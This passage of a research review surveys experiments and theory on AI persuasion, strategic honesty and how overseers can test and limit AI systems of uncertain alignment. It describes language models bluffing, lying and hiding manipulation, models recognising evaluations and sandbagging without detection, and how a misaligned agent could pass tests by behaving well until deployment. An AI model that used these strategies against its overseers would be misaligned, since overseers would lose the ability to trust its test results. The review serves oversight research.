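The label probably failed because people already knew they were talking to an AI. At least 98% of each group knew this afterwards, even without the label. The instructions did give people new information. People in the third group argued back more, found the chatbot more manipulative, and thought the campaign behind it deserved stronger penalties. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr can't separate the effect of knowing the aim from the effect of knowing about the concealment, because people learned about both at once.

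The chatbot had no information about which group a participant was in, so it could not exaggerate in response to the disclosure, as the advisers in the coin experiment could. A campaign that had to publish its chatbot's instructions could adapt them to a forewarned audience, so the remaining influence may be greater than 6.3 points.

A less specific warning can work almost as well. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) told Americans that developers or users can prompt language models to persuade, and that a model may present information selectively. In the first study, 1,992 people discussed housing policy with GPT-4.1, and in the second, 1,216 people discussed one of 15 political questions with Grok 4.5. Across both studies, warnings reduced the change in people's views by 48% (95% confidence interval 37% to 60%).

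Some people in the second study also learned which side the chatbot would take. The general warning reduced the change by 3.2 points and the specific one by 3.5, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Knowing the direction of a bias should help an observer correct for it, but the chatbot's side may have become obvious anyway soon after it started arguing. The estimates are also too imprecise to rule out a moderate benefit from the extra information.

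The true reduction in persuasion may be larger than 48%. The chatbots nearly always argued against people's initial views, and extreme answers tend to become more moderate when someone answers the same question twice. The chatbot may therefore not have caused some of the change in the unwarned group, and a warning could not have prevented that part.

The largest reduction came from a tool that comments on the conversation as it happens. Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026), in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, had 488 people ask for advice from a chatbot with a harmful hidden objective. For some participants, the tool marked manipulative passages, named the tactic (such as flattery or a false appeal to authority) and explained what hidden incentive it might serve. Those participants' beliefs shifted 78% less towards the chatbot's objective than the beliefs of people without the tool.

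In twelve preliminary interviews, Smith and colleagues found that people were less interested in the tool when the manipulation was obvious, so they made the chatbot subtler for the main experiment. The 78% figure therefore applies to manipulation that people might otherwise have missed. Because the tool revealed both tactics and incentives, the experiment doesn't show how much each contributed.

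### Labels that shoppers ignored

Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, found much less benefit from a warning. They asked 2,012 frequent readers to choose an e-book, and secretly picked a random fifth of the catalogue as "sponsored". Since sponsored books were on average no better or worse than the rest, people should have chosen one about 20% of the time without any promotion, so any excess over 20% measures the promotion's influence.

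The participants used either a search engine or a chatbot running on one of five leading models. Afterwards they said whether they had noticed any bias and, if so, which books they thought the system had favoured. The last column gives the average share of the books they named that were sponsored, counting people who reported no bias as zero.

| Type of promotion | Chose a sponsored book | Accuracy in spotting promoted books |
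|---|---|---|
| Search engine puts sponsored books near the top | 22% | 3% |
| Chatbot lists sponsored books first | 27% | 4% |
| Chatbot argues for sponsored books | 61% | 18% |
| Same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 56% | 35% |
| Chatbot argues for them and hides its aim | 41% | 10% |

The warning and labels reduced the chatbot's influence above chance by only about a seventh, and the difference was not statistically significant. After people chose a book, Salvi and colleagues offered everyone a dollar in place of it, then repeated the offer after revealing which books were sponsored. Between the two offers, the share who kept the book fell by about five percentage points, both among people who had seen the labels and among those whose chatbot had argued for sponsored books without labels. The labels apparently had not led people to take the sponsorship into account when choosing.

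Different stakes may explain part of the contrast with the political experiments. A reader who likes the sound of a sponsored book loses little by taking it and has no reason to think it is worse than the others. A voter who learns that a chatbot has been instructed to change her mind may have an opinion she wants to defend. The disclosures also differed. The "Sponsored" label showed which books the chatbot would favour but not how its descriptions were slanted, whereas the tool in Smith and colleagues' experiment pointed out such slant.

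In the last row, telling the chatbot to stay unnoticed made it harder to detect but removed about half of its influence above chance. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026) found that staying unnoticed limited influence even more in ordinary use. Its 3,160 participants first used a chatbot platform for four weeks without any attempt to persuade them. For the next eight weeks, some of them used a chatbot instructed to argue against their view of universal basic income, but only when the subject could come up without arousing suspicion. Their views moved by 0.034 standard deviations. A single openly persuasive conversation at the end of the study moved other participants' views by 0.36, about ten times as much.

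The covert chatbot had little effect mainly because such conversations seldom arose, so its results are weak evidence that users resisted it. They do suggest that experiments that assign people a topic and a persuader overstate how much influence a warning could remove. The result might differ for subjects that users often raise themselves, such as their health or what to buy.

### When the source might be honest

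In all of these persuasion experiments, the chatbots that people were warned about were trying to influence them, so more suspicion could only reduce the measured influence. As with the police investigators, an experiment would need to include some honest sources and check whether people still believed them to show that people had learned to tell sources apart. People who resist persuasion on a political question also don't necessarily get closer to the truth, since a chatbot with a hidden aim may still give accurate facts.

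Suppose the general with the doubtful informant hears a warning that lowers his trust in all informants from 90% to 70%. If 60% of them are loyal, his average loss falls from 0.33 to 0.25, but if 90% are loyal, it rises from 0.09 to 0.13. If he could instead identify the double agents and ignore only them, his average loss would fall in both cases, to 0.10 in the first and 0.025 in the second.

After Orchinik and Rand's warning, people's overall trust in generative AI fell by less than one point out of 100, which was not statistically significant. This is some evidence that the warning did not simply spread distrust. But a person can report the same trust in AI as before and still dismiss an honest chatbot in the conversation that follows the warning. Orchinik and Rand therefore want the warning tested on beneficial persuasion, such as conversations that talk people out of conspiracy theories.

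A warning that appears on every chatbot can shift a user's prior, but it can't help her tell an honest chatbot from a dishonest one. In an experiment where every chatbot was a persuader, the general warning worked as well as the specific one, but it might do worse where most are honest. Learning that a chatbot has instructions to argue for a fixed position and hide the fact does help her tell them apart, because an honest chatbot would not have such instructions. So does learning of a hidden incentive that a monitoring tool has correctly identified. A tool that had to infer an unfamiliar chatbot's incentives would sometimes flag an honest one, and its value would depend on how often that happened.

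Disclosing an agent's instructions is informative only to the extent that the disclosure is truthful. If a dishonest operator can claim a harmless purpose without penalty, the claim is no more informative than a tied adviser's promise to put the client first. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr therefore argue that disclosures of purpose should be legally binding and open to audit.

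## Simulated agents and language models as the strategic party

Researchers who study human agents have to infer what those agents wanted and what they expected the observer to believe. When the agent is software, researchers can specify its information and payoffs in its instructions and observe how it behaves.

*The Confidence Game*, by Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti, does this for an AI agent that tells a user how confident it is about each task before she decides whether to do it herself or delegate it. A finished task is worth 1 to her. Doing it herself always works, but the effort subtracts 0.5 from that, while delegating costs a fee of 0.1 and may fail. The agent succeeds at 85% of easy tasks and 15% of hard ones, and only the agent knows which kind it faces. The user should delegate if the chance of success is above 60%, so she would like to delegate the easy tasks and do the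 hard ones herself.

Agents differ in ability and in honesty. An able agent finds 80% of tasks easy, and a less able one finds 20% easy. An honest agent reports its true confidence, while a strategic one reports whatever confidence will earn it the most fees over two rounds. The user learns whether the agent could do a task only if she delegates it to the agent.

### How much honesty the user has to assume

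Suppose that strategic agents claim high confidence on every task. A high report then comes either from an easy task or from a strategic agent bluffing about a hard one. The *trust index* is the odds between these two:

trust index = probability that the task is easy / probability that it is hard and the agent is strategic

With the payoffs above, a high report is worth acting on if the index is at least 1.8. The table, an original calculation from this formula, shows what the user's prior must be for the index to reach that level.

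| Belief that the agent is able | Belief in its honesty needed to act on a high report |
|---|---|
| 10% | 80% |
| 30% | 66% |
| 50% | 44% |
| 70% | 9% |
| 90% | None |

Confidence in an agent's ability can therefore make up for doubts about its honesty. In the last row, the user would delegate even to an agent she knew to be strategic, because most of its tasks are easy.

In the final round, the user is in the region of *distrust* if the index is below 1.8, and she does every task herself whatever the agent reports. If the index is above 1.8, she is in the region of *conditional trust*, where she delegates after a high report, so every strategic agent sends one. Part of this region also allows *blind trust*, in which she delegates regardless of the report. Blind trust requires that the agent have a very strong reputation for ability and that the user doubt its honesty enough to think a low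 report might well come from a strategic agent with an easy task.

### Why honest reporting unravels

A strategic agent has no future reputation to protect in the final round, so it has no reason to be honest. Honest reporting isn't an equilibrium in the first round either. If the user expected every agent to report honestly, she would take a high report as proof that the task was easy. Easy tasks fail 15% of the time, so she would attribute any failure to bad luck. A strategic agent could then report high on a hard task, collect the fee and lose no trust if the task failed.

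In the first round, the strategic agent bluffs on every hard task if its reputation would survive a failure. If a failure after constant bluffing would lose it the user's trust, an impatient agent still bluffs on every hard task, but a patient one bluffs on only some. In some equilibria, strategic agents also claim low confidence on easy tasks, but only when the user thinks fewer than half of agents are honest.

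### A language model in the agent's place

To see what a real system would do, Arghal and colleagues gave the agent's role to gpt-oss-120b, a model that OpenAI released in 2025. In the prompt, they gave the model the payoffs, the user's priors and its true chance of success. They also told it that it was able and strategic, and that a strategic agent's report need not match the truth. The experiment covered 25 combinations of priors at four levels of patience, with 20 runs per setting for each kind of task, or 4,000 runs in all. No user took part, because the researchers could calculate how a perfect Bayesian would respond.

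The model expressed high confidence on 56% of the tasks it had just been told it would probably fail, and on 98% of the easy ones. It bluffed more when the user trusted it more, but this effect depended heavily on the instructions in the prompt.

| What the prompt asked for | Bluffs on hard tasks | Change as belief in honesty rises from 10% to 90% | Change as the current round's weight rises from 5% to 65% |
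|---|---|---|---|
| Only a report | 83% | −1 point | +10 points |
| A report and a prediction of the user's decision | 71% | +41 points | +1 point |
| A report, after thinking through both rounds | 62% | 0 | +22 points |
| The expected payoff from each report, then a report | 56% | +15 points | +15 points |

The last two prompts also included a note that the report would affect the next round. The model ignored the user's belief in its honesty when it only had to give a report, but exploited that belief strongly when it also had to predict her decision. An experiment with only one prompt would therefore be a poor guide to whether a model exploits trust.

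The model also underestimated how much it could mislead users, and would have misled them more often if it had judged them more accurately. It bluffed 72% of the time in cases where, in theory, a strategic agent should always bluff because the current fee matters most. Its stated payoffs implied a 68% chance that the user would act on a high report, when she was certain to. It also expected less than half of the next round's fee when its reputation would have survived any failure.

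Because the prompt called the model strategic and told it to maximize its payoff, these results show how it pursues fees when instructed to, but are weak evidence of whether it would do so unprompted. A second test replaced the artificial tasks with 478 multiple-choice mathematics questions, and the same model had to judge its own chances of answering correctly. When asked plainly, outside the game, it was 82% confident on average and right 73% of the time. Inside the game, its confidence rose to 86% and its accuracy fell to 67%, for reasons the researchers could not identify. Answers that it gave with at least 90% confidence were right 87% of the time outside the game and 74% inside it.

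### What a sophisticated user can recover

*The Confidence Game* also estimates how much the bluffing in the first test would harm users. A user who took reports at face value would lose 68% of what she could have gained by delegating to honest agents. Knowing exactly how often strategic agents bluff would recover only 29% of that loss, because the reports no longer contain the information needed to recover the other 71%. This unrecoverable share rises from 59% when one agent in ten is honest to 95% when nine in ten are, so knowing the rate of bluffing helps least when most agents are honest.

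The 68% estimate is less certain than the 56% estimate. The model made choices only for the first round, and the 68% estimate assumes that strategic agents always bluff in the second round, where about two-thirds of the loss occurs. It also assumes that less able agents bluff as often as able ones, although the less able agents bluffed 11 points less often in a smaller test.

Those figures assume that the user's priors are correct. If every agent is strategic, a user who believes all reports does better than one without an agent as long as at least 64% of agents are able. Above 73%, she also does better than a user who knows how agents bluff but has the wrong prior about how many are able or honest, because the second user rejects too many agents that would have succeeded. The second user's error is in her prior, whereas the general discussed earlier had the right prior but misunderstood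 how double agents behave.

### When the true type is missing from the list

The user in the Confidence Game at least knows which types of agent exist. *Mitigating Deception in a Cognitive Hierarchy with Off-Policy Counterfactual Anomaly Detection* (Alon, Barnby and colleagues, 2024) simulates an observer who doesn't. In each of twelve rounds, a sender offers a receiver a share of some money. If the receiver refuses, neither gets anything.

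The receiver thinks there are three types of sender. One makes offers at random. The other two are hagglers, who open with an offer close to zero and raise it when the receiver refuses, each up to a different limit. The receiver's best policy is to refuse a haggler's low offers and accept anything from a random sender, since refusing won't affect its next offer.

The actual sender is a fourth type, which reasons one level deeper by simulating how the receiver will interpret each offer. It opens with a fairly generous offer. A haggler would almost never do this, so the receiver concludes that the sender is random. The sender then cuts its offers sharply, and the receiver keeps accepting them. In the simulations, this sender kept 40% to 70% more than the receiver expected.

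Updating more carefully wouldn't help the receiver. A random sender is equally likely to produce any particular sequence of offers, so a stingy sequence fits that type as well as a generous one does. With offers in steps of 10%, a random sender would make six offers in a row of 10% or less only about once in 28,000 tries (original calculation). Bayes' rule ignores how rare this is because it only compares the listed types with one another. The ceiling on an observer's forecasting errors doesn't protect the receiver either, since it depends on the prior weight on the agent's actual strategy, which is zero here even if the prior is spread evenly over the listed types.

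Alon and colleagues therefore add a check for behaviour too unusual for any listed type. They call the result ℵ-IPOMDP, after a standard framework for agents that model one another. The receiver runs a file-compression program on the sequence of offers, which shrinks repetitive sequences more than random ones. It then compares how much the sequence shrinks with how much simulated sequences from each type do. The receiver also checks whether its total income falls in the range each type would produce. If every type fails, it refuses all further offers, which hurts both sides. The receiver can make this threat without understanding how the sender is deceiving it.

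The check only partly protects the receiver, because the deeper sender can simulate it too. The sender still poses as random, but it has to vary its offers and give the receiver enough to avoid an alarm. At one setting, the ratio of the sender's earnings to the receiver's fell by more than 40%. Stricter settings made the receiver stop dealing with senders that really were random, and some settings more than halved the receiver's income from one of the deceptive senders. No setting worked best against every sender. The receiver also can't tell whether an alarm comes from a deceiver or from its own slightly mistaken assumptions about a harmless sender.

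### Language models in persuasion games

Persuasion theory describes how an agent should exploit an observer's prior when the agent can commit to a rule for what it reports. *Verbalized Bayesian Persuasion* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2025) had language models play both sides of three such games in ordinary prose. In one, a professor writes recommendation letters for students, a third of whom are strong. An employer gains 1 by hiring a strong student and loses 1 by hiring a weak one, while the professor wants every student hired. In theory, the professor should praise all the strong students and half of the weak ones.

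The researchers left the models' weights unchanged and searched repeatedly for prompts that would improve each side's results against the other's current prompts, until neither side could gain much more. In place of a public commitment by the sender, they gave the receiver the main parts of the sender's instructions. The senders came to describe strong students accurately and some weak ones as strong, much as the theory predicts.

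Because the models had been through safety training, they tended not to hide information at first. The experiment therefore used another model to score drafts on how well they obscured the truth, but senders eventually lied about as often without this step, so the search for better prompts was enough to produce lying. In a version with several rounds and a receiver that remembered them, senders were honest at first, began lying when it proved advantageous, and lied less once receivers retaliated.

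These games show that language models can carry out a persuasion strategy when someone optimizes their prompts for it. They are weaker evidence of how the strategy depends on the observer's prior, because the three games differ in their payoffs as well as their priors.

Cheng and You (2025), in *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models*, measured how far one model could move another from its initial opinion on a disputed claim. Stronger models achieved larger shifts. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts, made a model with three billion parameters comparably persuasive to much larger ones, and it could also persuade observers it had not trained against. The observer in the main tests was a small language model. Forty-five people reviewed its changes of opinion and mostly found them reasonable, but a model that can move this observer may not move people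 as far.

To exploit what a particular observer believes, an agent needs some information about that observer. In *Readable Minds* (2026), language models played poker with or without a memory of earlier hands. In 18% of hands, models with a memory and some poker knowledge bluffed because they predicted that this particular opponent would fold. Models without a memory never bluffed for that reason, though they sometimes bluffed without such a prediction. This result is partly due to the design, since a model without a memory has no record on which to base a prediction.

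An agent may also be able to change the prior before presenting any evidence. *Information Design With Large Language Models* (2025) models *framing*, such as how a sender describes herself or her method, as setting the receiver's initial belief. Suppose the prosecutor's opening remarks raise the judge's prior that a defendant is guilty from 30% to 40%, although the true figure is still 30%. By this report's own calculation, the prosecutor can then design an investigation that convicts 77 of every 100 defendants instead of 60, and all 17 of the additional people convicted are innocent.

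### Agents that recognise a test

Developers test their models before release and publish the results in documents called system cards. Good behaviour in a test is weaker evidence if the model can tell that it is being tested. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 remarked significantly more often than earlier models that it was being evaluated. Anthropic also reported that the more capable Claude Mythos 5 was aware of being evaluated and reasoned about being graded at significant rates, and that it didn't always put these thoughts into words.

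OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) calls reasoning about how a task will be graded, rewarded or monitored *metagaming*. OpenAI counts it only when it appears in the model's written reasoning, so the count is too low if Astra, like Mythos 5, also metagames without writing it down. Astra was less likely than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, to write down incriminating thoughts. When testers told it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform without being detected.

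By most other measures, Astra behaved better than its predecessor. In a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks, monitors flagged it for serious misbehaviour about half as often. But a few days after publishing the card, OpenAI added that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability and should be considered alongside the findings on evaluation awareness. Apollo, an outside evaluator, made a stronger statement, quoted in the publication Transformer. It said that, given how often Astra recognised evaluations, low rates of misbehaviour "do not provide substantial evidence about the model's alignment or misalignment".

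A badly motivated model that recognises a test can pass it by behaving well, which brings the likelihood ratio of a pass closer to one. A well-meaning model may recognise a test too, so recognition is not itself a sign of bad goals. Suppose an overseer is 80% sure that a model is safe. Suppose also that a safe model never misbehaves, and that an unsafe one misbehaves in one task in 20 when it doesn't think it is being tested. The table, calculated for this report, gives the overseer's belief that the model is safe after 100 tests without misbehaviour.

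| Share of tests that an unsafe model recognises | Belief that the model is safe after 100 clean tests |
|---|---|
| None | 99.9% |
| 50% | 98% |
| 90% | 87% |
| All | 80% |

These figures assume that the unsafe model recognises each test independently, so that running more tests would eventually expose it. But tests from one developer may share a feature that lets the model recognise all of them. If there is a 90% chance that an unsafe model can recognise the whole set, the overseer's belief that the model is safe can't rise above 82%, however many tests it passes.

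## How much discretion to give an agent of unknown alignment

An overseer who is 80% sure that an AI is safe still has to decide what to let it do. Herrmann, Qian and colleagues (2025) show in *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* that letting the AI make one kind of decision for her requires much less alignment than letting it make every decision. The latter requires near-perfect alignment. She would have to expect that, if she learned exactly what the AI believed and wanted, she would come to share all its preferences.

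Suppose a bookmaker will offer a woman a bet that pays $1 if it rains, at a price she doesn't know yet. She thinks rain is 50% likely. An AI that shares her goals will forecast either 60% or 40%, but its forecasts are far too cautious, because it always rains after the higher one and never after the lower one. Whatever the price, she does at least as well by letting the AI decide. But if the bookmaker instead offered the same bet for 90 cents, counting only if the AI forecast 60%, she should take it herself, because the AI would turn it down.

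Herrmann and colleagues add that a capable AI may face different problems from the ones its user would have faced, so the user has to compare the problems as well as the decision-makers. In other models, the AI is assumed to be worth using for something, and the question is how tightly to restrict it.

### Choosing what the AI may see

*Friend or Foe* (Fudenberg and Liang, 2025) restricts an AI by controlling the information it receives. A hospital must decide who gets a risky treatment, such as an ablation for an irregular heartbeat. Treating a patient who needs it scores 1, treating one who doesn't scores −1, and leaving a patient alone scores 0. The hospital knows that 40% of patients need the treatment, but not which ones. Treating everyone would score −0.2 per patient on average, so without help the hospital treats nobody.

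The hospital now tells the AI which patients carry a certain genetic marker, and asks how the marker relates to the need for treatment. The hospital knows that 40% of patients carry the marker, and it rejects any answer that contradicts the figures it already has. Suppose the carriers are exactly the patients who need treatment. An aligned AI reports this, the hospital treats the carriers, and the score is 0.4 per patient.

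A hostile AI instead claims that no carriers need treatment and that two-thirds of the other patients do. Those other patients are 60% of the total, so the claim implies that 40% of all patients need treatment, which fits everything the hospital knows. The hospital treats the wrong 60% of its patients and scores −0.6. It can check only the totals, like the buyers who could see a car dealer's pass rate but not which cars he had passed.

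Fudenberg and Liang call this choice of marker the *trust point*. At the *distrust point*, the hospital tells the AI nothing new and scores 0 whether the AI is aligned or hostile. At the *hedge point* between them, the hospital gives the AI data on an attribute that just under 20% of patients have. To get the other patients treated, a hostile AI would have to claim that at least half of them need treatment. That would be more than 40% of all patients, which the hospital knows is false. The AI can therefore influence only the treatment of the small group, and the score is about 0.2 at best and −0.2 at worst.

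For several priors, the table gives the hospital's best choice, calculated for this report from these scores. Expected harm is the probability that the AI is hostile multiplied by the damage it does if it is hostile.

| Probability that the AI is aligned | Attribute to reveal | Expected score | Expected harm from hostile AIs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | One that 40% of patients have | 0.30 | 0.06 |
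| 70% | One that 40% of patients have | 0.10 | 0.18 |
| 60% | One that just under 20% have | 0.04 | 0.08 |
| 40% | None | 0 | 0 |

The hospital should switch to revealing the rarer marker when the probability that the AI is aligned falls below two-thirds, and reveal nothing when it falls below one-half. Expected harm is greatest just above two-thirds, where the hospital trusts the AI barely enough to reveal the more common marker.

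Rare attributes give the most protection when the hospital already knows roughly what most patients need. If only 25% need treatment, a hostile AI can use an attribute that 1% of patients have to get at most that 1% wrongly treated. If exactly half need treatment, the same attribute gives no such protection, because the AI can plausibly claim that just over half of the other 99% need it.

A hospital with several groups of patients should therefore hedge first in the group where the share needing treatment is furthest from half. In Fudenberg and Liang's example, 65% of one group and 52% of another need treatment. Hedging in the first group loses 0.05 per patient if the AI is aligned and gains 0.35 if it is hostile, so it is worthwhile once the chance of hostility exceeds one in eight. In the second group, it loses 0.44 and gains 0.48, so the chance of hostility must exceed 48%.

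These thresholds assume that the attribute is as useful as possible to an aligned AI and as dangerous as possible with a hostile one. But many attributes are unrelated to the need for treatment. In that case, an aligned AI can add nothing, while a hostile one can still tell its story about the other 60% and lower the score to −0.12. If half of all such markers are useless, the 40% marker is better than nothing only when the AI is at least 64% likely to be aligned, up from 60%.

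The hospital can do better if it knows something about how informative an attribute could be. Suppose 30% of patients need treatment and the AI is equally likely to be aligned or hostile. With an attribute that might mean anything, the hospital can't expect to gain. But suppose 16% of patients have a certain attribute, and the hospital knows that at least 16% of the patients with it, and at least 16% of those without it, need treatment. An aligned AI may then find that everyone with the attribute needs treatment, which scores 0.16. A hostile AI can lower the score only to −0.11, because some of the patients it picks need treatment. In Fudenberg and Liang's solution, the ideal attribute can show for certain that a patient needs treatment, but never that a patient doesn't.

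### Limiting what the AI may do

An AI's goals can also differ from its overseer's by degrees. Bergemann, Koh and Morris (2026), in *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control*, consider an AI that knows the right action but prefers a higher one. Say the AI sets a project's budget. The right budget is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1 million dollars, and the AI wants to spend *b* more than the right budget. The overseer's loss is the square of the difference between the actual budget and the right one. She doesn't know *b*, but her belief about it has mean *b̄* and variance σ². She can limit what the AI may spend.

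The best limit is

1 − √(*b̄*² + σ²)

provided that no possible bias exceeds the limit itself. If *b̄* is 0.2 and σ is 0.1, the limit is 0.78 million dollars. The overseer's average loss is then 0.033, compared with 0.05 if the AI could spend whatever it liked and 0.083 if she fixed the budget at half a million without consulting it.

The formula comes from comparing the benefit and harm of raising a limit *a* slightly. Raising it helps when the right budget is above *a*, and hurts when the right budget is a little below *a* and the AI overspends up to the limit. Over all possible budgets, the total benefit is proportional to (1 − *a*)² and the total harm to *b*². At the best limit the two are equal on average, so (1 − *a*)² equals the average of *b*². That average is the square of the mean bias plus the variance, so the formula gives these two terms equal weight.

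A client who knows that advisers add five points on average can subtract five from any report. An overseer can't make the same correction to money an AI has already spent, so the AI's average bias matters even when she knows it exactly.

The table applies their formulas to an AI that is equally likely to have a bias of *b̄* + σ or *b̄* − σ.

| Average bias (*b̄*) | Uncertainty (σ) | Best limit | Loss with full discretion | Loss with the best limit |
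|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0 | 0.80 | 0.040 | 0.029 |
| 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.78 | 0.050 | 0.033 |
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.72 | 0.080 | 0.044 |
| 0.4 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.160 | 0.075 |
| 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.59 | 0.170 | 0.073 |
| 0.4 | 0.15 | 0.57 | 0.183 | 0.070 |

With full discretion, uncertainty about the AI's bias always raises the loss. With the best limit on discretion, it raises the loss at an average bias of 0.2 but lowers it at 0.4. In the second case, the limit already prevents much of what a very biased AI would do, so a bias of 0.5 instead of 0.4 adds only 0.012 to the loss, while a bias of 0.3 lowers it by 0.016. In general, reducing this uncertainty raises the loss when the best limit is less than twice the average bias, which is always true when the average bias is above one-third.

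Bergemann and colleagues compare an AI whose bias is known with one whose bias is uncertain but has the same average. They call the narrower belief greater "interpretability", but their comparison doesn't imply that an overseer is sometimes better off not investigating an AI. If she could find out whether a particular AI's bias was 0.3 or 0.5, she would set the limit at 0.7 or 0.5 respectively, and her average loss would fall from 0.073 to 0.069 (calculated for this report).

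An overseer gains nothing by asking an AI how biased it is and setting a different limit on its discretion for each answer. The AI can give any answer, whatever its bias, and a more biased AI wants a looser limit when the overseer would want to give it a tighter one. Bergemann and colleagues prove that a single limit does at least as well as any set of limits that depends on the AI's answer.

### Capable agents that feign weakness

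When an overseer tests an AI's capabilities, a weak AI can't fake a pass, but a capable one may fail on purpose, which AI researchers call *sandbagging*. Leading AI companies make deployment depend on capability tests and apply stricter safeguards to more capable models, so an AI that wants more freedom may have a reason to do badly.

Suppose a weak AI can manage budgets of up to 0.9 and has a bias of 0.1, while a strong one can manage any budget and has a bias of 0.4. If the overseer knew which one she had, she would set a limit of 0.9 for the weak AI and 0.6 for the strong one. But if she used a test to tell them apart, the strong AI would fail it deliberately to get the higher limit. If the two are equally likely, her best option is to set a limit of 0.71 for both, which makes the test pointless.

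If the strong AI instead has a bias of 0.1 and the weak one 0.4, the ideal limits become 0.9 for the strong AI and 0.6 for the weak one. The strong AI then has no reason to fail the test and the weak one can't pass it, so the test works as well as if the overseer could see which AI was strong.

Bergemann and colleagues prove the general versions of both results. Testing is no better than setting a single limit if bias rises with capability, but it is as good as full knowledge if bias falls with capability. The overseer therefore needs a prior about how bias and capability are related to tell whether a low score is informative.

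### Tests that look like the real task

A behavioural test is useless if a misaligned agent can recognise it and behave well until deployment. *Imperfect Recall and AI Delegation* (Chen, Ghersengorin and Petersen, 2024) models an agent that can't tell tests from deployment. An overseer runs *N* tests and deploys the agent only if it behaves well in all of them. An aligned agent always behaves well. A misaligned agent receives a payoff of *R* if it is deployed and behaves badly, −1 if it is deployed and behaves well, and 0 if it is never deployed.

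Because every occasion looks the same to the misaligned agent, it has to behave well with the same probability *p* each time. Its expected payoff is

*p*ᴺ × [*R* − (*R* + 1)*p*]

which is highest when

*p* = [*N*/(*N* + 1)] × [*R*/(*R* + 1)]

Suppose *R* is 9. With ten tests, the agent has an 82% chance of behaving well on each occasion and a 13% chance of passing all ten. With 50 tests, the first chance rises to 88%, but the second falls to about 1 in 500. The tests *screen* the agent, because it sometimes gives itself away. They also *discipline* it, because an agent that passes will probably behave well in the real task too. The agent never behaves well more than 90% of the time, because it would then lose on average by being deployed.

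Sometimes the overseer should deploy an agent that she knows is misaligned. If she gains as much from good behaviour as she loses from bad behaviour, an agent that behaves well 90% of the time is worth having. She can announce a long series of tests, set the pass mark at just under 90% good behaviour, and promise to deploy any agent that passes. A misaligned agent will then behave well just often enough to pass.

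This works only if she can bind herself to the promise. Otherwise she would want to deploy such an agent whatever its results, and it would have no reason to behave. Chen and colleagues show that without a binding promise she can do no better than if she could identify the aligned agents and deploy only those, but that with enough tests she can get as close to that as she likes.

The assumptions about memory are strong. The overseer must be able to run identical copies of the agent, or reset it after each test, so that it never remembers earlier tests. The agent knows how the procedure works but not which stage it has reached. The overseer must also recognise every instance of bad behaviour in a test. The agent may see clues about which stage it is in, as long as every clue it could see in deployment also has some minimum chance of appearing in each test.

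If the agent remembers earlier tests, the overseer can still keep it unsure whether a task is real by drawing the number of tests at random, but again only if she can commit to the number drawn. Suppose she can't, and the agent knows that there will never be more than 50 tests. If she deploys a misaligned agent after the fiftieth, it knows the task is real and behaves badly. It may have behaved perfectly until then, so she learns nothing from a clean record. Chen and colleagues prove that tests can't help her in this case, and she should decide on her prior alone.

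*AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to a coding assistant that has a 50% chance of being misaligned. A company runs 1,000 tests and then uses the assistant 10,000 times. If the company assumes that a misaligned assistant would plant a security flaw in 1% of tasks whether or not it was being tested, 1,000 clean tests reduce the chance of misalignment to less than one in 20,000.

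A strategic assistant that can't recognise tests would instead plant flaws in about one task in 1,000. It would have a 37% chance of passing all the tests, and if it passed, it would then plant about ten flaws. By Bayes' rule, an assistant that passes is still 27% likely to be misaligned. The company should therefore expect 2.7 flaws from an assistant that passes, about 600 times as many as under its original assumption.

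In this example, further tests barely change the 37%, whereas in Chen and colleagues' model the pass rate falls towards zero. The results differ because of how much each agent dislikes behaving well. Chen and colleagues' agent would rather not be deployed than behave well, so it has to misbehave fairly often to make deployment worthwhile. The coding assistant is indifferent between producing secure code and not being deployed, so it can wait. More tests then reduce the number of flaws it plants, but hardly improve the chance of catching it.

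Running more tests doesn't help if real use often contains a clue that could never appear in a test. A misaligned assistant can behave perfectly until it sees that clue and knows it isn't being tested, so it will pass any number of tests. Kovařík and colleagues also point out that an assistant may have ways of doing harm that look like normal work, and no number of tests will expose these.

### What happens when the prior is wrong

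In Fudenberg and Liang's model, the prior is the probability that the AI is aligned. If the hospital puts it at 90% when the truth is 50%, it reveals the 40% marker and scores −0.1 per patient, whereas revealing nothing would have scored 0. But an attribute shared by just under 20% of patients never exposes more than 20% of them, however many AIs are hostile. This protection depends only on which reports the hospital will accept, so it holds even if the hospital is wrong that 40% of patients need treatment. However, it prevents an honest AI from reporting findings that contradict the 40% figure.

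The overseer who limits an AI's spending has no such guarantee. Suppose she sets the limit at 0.78 because she expects a bias of about 0.2, but the real bias is 0.4. By an original calculation, her loss is 0.085, slightly more than if she had fixed the budget without the AI. If the AI has no bias, the limit is tighter than necessary, but her loss is only 0.004. Measured against the best limit for each case, expecting too little bias adds nearly three times as much loss as expecting too much.

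An overseer who uses indistinguishable tests depends less on her prior about alignment. A misaligned agent's behaviour depends on its payoffs and the number of tests, and her prior affects only how many clean results she needs before deploying. But she has to be right about what the agent wants and what it can recognise. Even with an accurate prior of 50%, the coding company would get a badly wrong estimate after testing if it assumed that misaligned assistants misbehave at a fixed rate.

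The spending limit also relies on a prior about the world, since the formula treats every budget between 0 and 1 as equally likely to be right. *Delegation without Priors* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) drops that assumption. Its overseer doesn't know which budgets are likely to be right and wants to minimize her worst-case expected loss. A fixed limit no longer helps her. If the AI's bias is 0.2, a limit of 0.8 leads to a loss of 0.04 when the right budget is 1, which equals the worst-case loss under full discretion. No fixed rule does better than giving the AI full discretion if its bias is at most 0.5 and none if it is higher.

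She can do better by choosing the rule at random. For a bias of 0.5, she might fix the budget at 0.25 a third of the time and otherwise let the AI choose anything from 0.5 to 1. This lowers her worst expected loss from 0.25 to 0.19. The best random rule lowers it to 0.17. That rule always allows one default budget, never allows budgets just above the default, and sometimes allows a range of much higher ones. The AI then departs from the default only when the right budget is high enough to justify a large increase.

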